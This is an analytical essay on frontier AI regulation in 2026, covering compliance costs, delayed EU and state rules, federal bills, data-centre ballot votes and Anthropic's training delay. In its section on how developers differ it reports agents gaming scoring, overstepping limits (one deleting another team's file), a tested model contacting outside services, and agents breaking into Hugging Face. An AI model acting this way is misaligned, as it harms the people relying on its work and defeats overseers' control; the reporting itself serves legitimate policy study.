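The European Commission estimates that the AI Act will cost companies between €23,850 and €40,400 for certain high-risk systems (Jordan Mills, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, 2026). High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. The Commission proposed the law, so it has some reason to keep its estimate low. Companies may spend more than this out of caution, since fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover.

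In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation gets money from technology companies, estimated that compliance would cost a small company with one high-risk AI system up to €400,000. Most of that was for setting up a quality management system, so a company that already had one would pay much less.

Neither figure is much use for estimating the burden on frontier developers, whose models come under a different part of the AI Act. California's SB 53 is a better guide. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose such a company needs 20 people to write its framework, prepare its reports and deal with the state, and each costs $500,000 a year. That comes to $10 million a year, or 2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for the biggest. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4, now a very old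 model, had cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. Even if 20 people is several times too low, the added cost is far smaller than the doubling or quadrupling of costs that reactor builders faced.

Delayed releases could cost AI companies much more than compliance staff do. If a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month and a safety review holds it up for two months, the company loses up to $1 billion, a hundred times what it spends on those staff. So if AI rules kept tightening, the burden would probably show up in longer release delays before it showed up in legal budgets.

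Whether the rules are worth the money depends on how much risk they remove. If five frontier developers each spend $10 million a year on compliance, the rules would have to cut the annual chance of a $1 billion disaster by five percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by 0.05 points, to justify the $50 million total. The second reduction seems easy to achieve if AI is anywhere near as dangerous as its critics think. But even a cheap rule can be a waste if it removes little risk, and SB 53 didn't even require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

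### Rules that governments delayed or dropped

The EU has postponed much of the AI Act. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which gave companies 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, to comply with the rules for most standalone high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The omnibus also simplifies some duties for small organisations. However, it adds restrictions on AI-generated intimate images of real people and of children (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*).

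The changes to the AI Act left most of its duties in place. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) says the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On that view, companies have more time to prepare for the same burden.

The delay also did not apply to frontier developers. The EU's AI Office received its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on schedule, in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). Europe gave hiring software more time but not the models that might cause a catastrophe, which is a sensible choice if a government has to relax its rules somewhere.

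Colorado went further than the EU. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued to stop the broad AI law the state had passed in 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) as saying that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements." Proposals for frontier AI had already become milder. The Carnegie Endowment found that after the fight over SB 1047, state legislators shifted from making developers liable for harm to making them disclose more.

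### The attempt to override state laws

Politicians in Washington have spent more than a year trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. In 2025, senators proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules and tied it to federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation could override a law like Colorado's. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to cancel a state law.

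Only Congress could settle the matter quickly, and its proposals have become steadily more favorable to the states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thought the override made it "net-negative as written".

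The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, was narrower. It would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan rewrote it so that states could keep any law stricter than the federal one. As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws, and the Democrats take control of the House in January.

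All this is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI rules only get stricter. Companies and the White House have pushed back hard, often successfully. Congress changed direction after Anthropic's Mythos model showed in April how well AI could hack, and after that summer's break-ins.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Eleven had cleared a committee by mid-September, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the House floor. Three serious bills on frontier safety had emerged by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. In October Politico also published a draft bill that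 Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The proposals differ in what they would make developers do:

| Proposal | Main demand on developers | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Evaluations and disclosure, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A licence for each advanced model before its release | Independent organisations |
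| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Results: models must meet government safety standards | Government staff inside the companies |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluations | Registered evaluators, whom the developers may pay |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that have certain "precursor" traits. Reason magazine argued in November 2026 that the bill would make some of today's AI illegal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that senators didn't expect it or two rival AI bills to advance.

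FRONTIER would probably be the cheapest of the three serious bills, since it relies most on paperwork and outside evaluation. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, who supports the bill, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with AI but competing private verifiers could. His worry about fixed rules is fair, though he is also arguing for a market that Fathom wants to create.

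MONITOR looks most like nuclear licensing, though Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The danger is that models could queue for testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says pre-release testing is effective only if the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has enough staff to keep up with every new model. An agency with too few staff must either approve models without adequate testing or make companies wait, as the overstretched AEC did in the late 1960s. The Institute also notes that with only about five frontier developers, the government might do the tests itself, faster and more independently than private firms would.

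SAFE could reduce risk the most, but its requirements could also grow the most. It would require testing before companies used models internally, which SB 53's critics would welcome after the Hugging Face attack, and it would make developers liable for unintended harm their models did to others. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities. A regulator with that much discretion can add requirements without asking Congress, as the NRC could. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, and by then the leading developers will have replaced their models several times.

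The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes". The regulator would determine whether that means removing old rules or just adding new ones.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft would put the least pressure on developers. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The developer could pay the evaluator,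 as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. He also feared that Congress would pass it and consider the problem solved. The attack on Hugging Face involved both a cyberattack and models escaping control, but it killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Under the draft's threshold, the government probably couldn't have blocked the models on that evidence alone.

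Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had published months earlier into legal language, and that it left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wasn't satisfied, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it wants, and that negotiations usually lead to something weaker. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic did agree to rewrite the part that would override state laws, which it said was "not precise enough". This was a small, quick win for outside critics, though it changed only the wording of a draft, not any model.

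### Do heavy rules protect big companies?

Many people share the FTC chairman's suspicion that big AI companies want rules that would shut out smaller competitors. A compliance bill of €40,000 is 4 percent of revenue for a company that earns €1 million a year, but only 0.004 percent for one that earns €1 billion. OpenAI also gave people grounds for suspicion when it openly called for licensing of powerful models a few years ago.

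Legislators have mostly exempted small companies from frontier AI rules. SB 53's revenue threshold excludes nearly every start-up from its main duties. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June federal draft applied only to developers earning more than $50 million. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes a bill that ties coverage to research spending. The EU's high-risk rules are harder on small companies. A business that puts its own name on another company's AI system, or adapts it for a high-risk use, takes on the duties of the company that made it.

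The behaviour of the big companies also fits poorly with the theory that heavy rules protect them. If that were true, they should want such rules, but OpenAI opposed SB 53 until the Hugging Face attack, and the industry has raised large sums to fight state regulation. Anthropic's draft suggests a more plausible worry, which is that large developers will ask for light rules that also stop the states from passing stricter ones. Nuclear power is a warning to any company that hopes to benefit from heavy rules, because the requirements of the 1970s didn't protect the reactor manufacturers, who stopped getting American orders.

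### Why would someone who wants a halt care about good rules?

Some opponents of nuclear power welcomed rules that raised costs without improving safety, and people who want to stop AI might do the same. PauseAI, for example, gains nothing obvious from a cheap, well-designed test that assures OpenAI its next model is safe to release.

But most people who want a halt to AI want it because they think AI is dangerous. Amory Lovins objected even to safe reactors, but a campaigner who fears extinction has no reason to object to a safe AI, and has a strong reason to want tests that could show whether an AI is safe. Raising costs is also a poor way to stop companies this rich. A rule that added $50 million to the cost of developing a model might put a small developer out of business, but it would hardly slow a frontier one.

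Some of these groups do ask for effective rules, rather than rules that only make AI more expensive. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter asking Senate leaders for enforceable safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, signed it alongside Consumer Reports and Encode.

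Requirements could still ratchet up, though. The letter calls its demands "the minimum threshold", so the signatories will presumably ask for more if they win, and state legislatures could add requirements of their own. Opponents who worry mainly about jobs or data centres may also want a rule that makes AI more expensive, even if it makes no model safer.

### What the nuclear ratchet had that AI doesn't

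Reactors took years to build, and regulators could change the rules during construction. AI developers release new models every few months, so most new rules will apply to models that nobody has started training, and developers can plan for them.

Safety improvements are also easier to spread in software than across nuclear plants. After the Browns Ferry fire, each plant had to reroute its own cables, but an AI developer that builds a better filter can usually apply it to every copy of a model at once.

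Utilities could often pass their costs on to customers who had no other supplier. AI companies can raise prices only so far before users leave for a competitor, so they have more reason to resist an expensive rule, and the history of SB 1047 suggests they are good at it. But competition also makes delay more damaging. A model released a year late may be obsolete, whereas a reactor that opened a year late still had decades of electricity to sell.

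No AI regulator yet has the NRC's standing power to add requirements, which is the biggest difference from nuclear regulation, though any of the three serious bills could create a regulator with that power. Congress could make requirements less likely to keep piling up by having each one expire after a few years unless the regulator showed that it still reduced a real danger. AI models change so quickly that most requirements would need rewriting by then anyway.

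## Whether opposition shifts AI work to less careful developers or places

When Germany closed working reactors, fossil fuels replaced much of the lost electricity and the air got dirtier. Opposition to AI could backfire in a similar way. A data centre that one town refuses may go up in another town or country. Customers and researchers may leave a careful developer for a careless one. And people who can't get a closed model, which runs only on computers its developer controls, may turn to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and alter.

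AI executives use this risk as a reason to keep building. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns that holding back altogether may just put AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". But he also asks the whole industry to slow down, so he doesn't think every restriction backfires.

### Towns that turned data centres away

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres on 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other reporters counted towns. Bloomberg found that only one town out of dozens had voted in favour of data centres, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40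 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that nearly 40 voted against.

The totals combine different kinds of decisions. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists some of the results. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centres outright. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the seven votes in Illinois were only advisory.

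Sunbury's 25-megawatt limit prevents developers from training frontier models there but still lets them run the models, though voters were probably thinking about the power grid. If each AI chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 25 megawatts will run about 12,000 to 17,000 chips. That is plenty for answering customers' questions but far fewer than developers now use to train a frontier model.

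According to Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, voters complained mainly about electricity bills and local control. They also worried about water, noise and land. A local ban on data centers deals with all of these concerns, at least for the people who live there. It doesn't change how anyone trains or tests a model, because a developer would use the same data, staff and safety tests in a building fifty miles away.

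If the project does move, so does the local harm. Mahoney describes the votes as part of a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. If well-organised towns keep refusing, the noise and pollution could end up near people with less influence over their councils.

A month after the votes, it is too early to know which projects companies will cancel, move or find a way to build anyway. New limits on construction won't close the more than 200 data centres already running in Ohio. Companies may have many other places to build, since about 40 of the more than 19,000 municipalities in the United States said no. But a company that moves a project has to find land and wait for another grid connection, so even if the project eventually gets built, it may open a year or two late.

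State governments could do much more than towns. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the new governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won the Senate race there, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost the state nearly $3.3 billion.

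If several large states stopped construction, American developers would run short of computing power. This would slow them all, but companies that had already built their data centres would gain on those that hadn't, regardless of their safety records. Some companies would also look to build abroad, where American regulators and campaigners have less influence over them.

### How much developers differ

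Shifting AI work from one developer to another affects safety only if some developers are less careful than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, and the results vary widely. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or oversteps a limit it should respect. In one run, an agent that was meant to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

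Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each version of a scenario five times, and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated. These are some of the results, including those reported by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
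| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models cover almost the whole range. A customer who switches from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash gets a much bigger increase in cheating than one who switches from Anthropic to Neon. Sorting companies into careful and careless ones is therefore too simple. A campaign that pushed a developer's customers towards its cheaper or older models could do harm even if none of them changed supplier.

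Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could be from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the model may cheat about as often as Neon. The gap between 4 percent and 51 percent is too large to be due to chance.

A British study ranks the top two companies in the opposite order. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five earlier models on hacking tests. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside its assigned task or broke the rules. OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of the tests and Anthropic's two in 7.8 to 9.1 percent, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. AISI treats its figures as minimums because it used another AI model to detect cheating, and that model can miss cases. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one of the tested models wrote and ran code that contacted internet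 services outside the institute, which set off a security alert.

Cheating is also only one kind of danger. Gray Swan separately tests how easily people can get help with chemical or biological weapons, and how well agents resist instructions hidden in a web page or document (indirect prompt injection). Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's but were among the best at resisting hidden instructions.

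The tracker also doesn't measure how well a company protects its model files, what it tests before using a model internally, or whether it reports accidents. OpenAI has the lowest cheating rate, but its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The company may have fixed a great deal in four months, or behaviour on ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to behaviour in a hacking test with the filters off.

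Gray Swan has commercial interests here too. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working on more benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies it tests.

Even with these faults, the results make it hard to argue that all developers are interchangeable. They don't show whether restrictions push customers towards less careful ones, but a recent event could help answer that. According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A study of which models customers used in those weeks would be the closest equivalent in AI to Severnini's work on the coal plants that replaced the Tennessee Valley's reactors.

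### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to better protect its files from theft.

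According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. Public pressure could therefore have been one of the motives, along with the warnings from Anthropic's own staff, but his statement doesn't establish that campaigners influenced the decision.

If a careful company slows down alone, its rivals may take the lead. Amodei called a six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the delay matters much less. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The group's model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days,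 or about an hour and a half for each day that pretraining waits.

The estimate is so low because the model assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. The company's staff can look for better algorithms, run smaller experiments and improve their existing AI models, which help them do this work. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they have found. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, and all of the project's forecasts have wide margins of error.

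The real delay could be longer than three days, because the assumption that Anthropic's other research will continue at the same speed may be wrong. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer, which would slow that other research.

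Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. These waits slow progress more than the pretraining delay does, because they apply again to every new model:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work |
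|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |

The second row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one, and this limits the delay.

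Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much the delay helps, which also determines how much displacement to fear. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Losing six weeks of progress would use up about half of that lead, while losing two or three days would use up about 3 percent. The delay can't both use up much of Anthropic's lead and barely change when dangerous AI arrives, unless rivals make up nearly all of the lost progress.

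Neither estimate includes one benefit of the security work. A thief who copied a frontier model's files could give a careless developer the world's most advanced AI overnight, without the chips or years of research needed to build it. Spending six weeks protecting the files makes this kind of displacement less likely, even if the delay itself achieves nothing.

Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices, a process he calls a race to the top. He tells new hires to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made the difference, and says those companies soon become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this idea but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which makes its rivals race too. If they copy its speed as well as its precautions, safety practices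 could improve while the time to use them shrinks.

### Open and Chinese models

Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are also some months behind the best closed models.

Openness and carelessness often go together in AI development, but not always. Open models from Nvidia and from two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot, were among the worst for cheating in Gray Swan's tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Two closed American models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse than any of them.

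Open models are also dangerous in a way that doesn't depend on their scores, because anyone who has the files can train out the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back. But when an open model is nine months behind the closed ones, banks, hospitals and software companies have had that long to prepare for its abilities. If campaigners slow the leading companies while open developers keep going, that preparation time gets shorter.

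A law that delayed the release of closed models would probably move some users to open models quickly, because a customer can switch in an afternoon. Moving the development of frontier models to China would be much harder.

Chips are the biggest obstacle to AI work moving to China. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls. Without these chips, Chinese developers can't easily take over work that Americans give up. Power is less of a problem for them, since China adds far more generating capacity each year than the United States does. Talent is somewhere in between, because a researcher who is tired of safety reviews at one American company can join another, but is much less likely to move to Beijing.

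China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots with the government and put them through a security assessment. These rules are largely about political content, so they do little to prevent a catastrophe. But the Chinese government could use them to hold back a dangerous model, with fewer legal obstacles than an American regulator would face.

Chinese progress may also depend partly on American progress. Developers learn from one another's papers and products, and a company that is behind can save a lot of work by copying what has already succeeded. If American developers slow down, there is less to copy, and Chinese developers may slow down too. The American lead would then shrink less than expected, though nobody knows how much less.

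Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He estimates that America's lead is shorter than that. But he argues that the United States can hold China back in other ways, and that its advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland doubts this. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which the United States could manage only if China slowed down too.

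### Slowing everyone at once

Campaigners have a good reply to the fear of displacement. If pressure reaches every developer, or persuades governments to restrain all of them, a careful company can slow down without losing customers or its lead. The protesters outside Anthropic's office in March asked for such a joint pause.

For a weekend in September, a joint slowdown by AI developers seemed possible. Amodei published his first essay on a Saturday morning, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed to slow down, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, had opposed the idea two days earlier. The American and Chinese governments didn't join in.

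On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The Associated Press reported that they accused the companies' leaders of illegally colluding by publicly supporting a slowdown. Competition law is meant to stop companies from agreeing to sell less or improve their products more slowly, because such agreements usually hurt customers. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

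Whatever the court decides, the suit makes it hard for companies to choose how to slow down. Anthropic can delay its own model without breaking competition law, but that kind of restraint is the most likely to send work to a rival. A promise to pause if everyone else does would prevent this, but of the two options it is more likely to look like a cartel. A law that required every developer to slow down would solve both problems, because companies that obey the same statute aren't conspiring. Campaigners therefore have a practical reason to put more effort into legislation than into extracting promises.

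American law can't bind Chinese developers. The protests have spread to Britain and India, but Chinese citizens can't organise an independent campaign against their country's AI companies. After Chernobyl, reactors in democracies grew older while China kept building new ones, and opposition to AI could produce the same split between countries.

Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and says authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

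The disagreement is mainly about how China would respond to an American pause. If its leaders fear losing control of AI as much as American researchers do, a pause could start serious talks. If they see it as a chance to catch up, the United States would lose part of a lead that may be only six months long. Both governments would also want to verify that the other was keeping its word. Inspectors could count data centres and chips, since large data centres are easy to see from the air and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. They would find it much harder to tell what the chips were being used for.

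### A break-even test for AI

The break-even formula used earlier for reactors can show how much these uncertainties matter. For AI, d is the fraction of a developer's work that is lost, s is the safety gain on the rest, m is the share of the lost work that others take over, and k is how dangerous the replacement work is compared with the original.

The simplest case is a data centre that moves to the next town. The same developer does all the same work there with the same care, so the risk from the model doesn't change.

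Anthropic's delay is more interesting. Suppose it makes the company's work 10 percent safer and others take over 80 percent of whatever Anthropic loses. Both numbers are invented for the example. For d, Amodei and Lifland suggest very different values. Six weeks is about 12 percent of a year's progress, while two or three days is about 0.7 percent. For k, Gray Swan's cheating rates give a rough idea of the range if each model's rate is divided by the 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Cheating on ordinary tasks is a poor stand-in for the chance of a catastrophe, so the table shows how the calculation works, not what the delay will do:

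| Who takes over the lost work | k | Change in harm if d is 0.7% | Change in harm if d is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.2 | −11% | −19% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 2 | −10% | −2% |
| The open-weight model that cheated least | 4 | −8% | +18% |
| The open-weight model that cheated most | 11 | −4% | +85% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 12 | −4% | +94% |

Whether the delay reduces harm depends on how much work moves elsewhere. If Lifland is right and hardly any does, the delay reduces harm no matter who picks up that work, even if the replacement is 18 times as dangerous. If Anthropic loses a full six weeks, the delay does net harm once the replacement is more than about 2.2 times as dangerous, and the most important thing to know is then who the rival is.

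If the six-week delay made Anthropic's work no safer, it would help only if k was below 1.25, no matter how little work moved. But with d at 0.7 percent, even the worst replacement in the table would then raise total harm by only about 6 percent.

Campaigners have more control over m than over k, since they can't do much to make xAI or a Chinese laboratory more careful. Suppose a law or international agreement covered most rivals, so that they took over only 10 percent of the lost work instead of 80 percent. Even with the full six-week loss, the delay would then reduce harm unless the replacement work was more than 17 times as dangerous, a higher ratio than any in the table.
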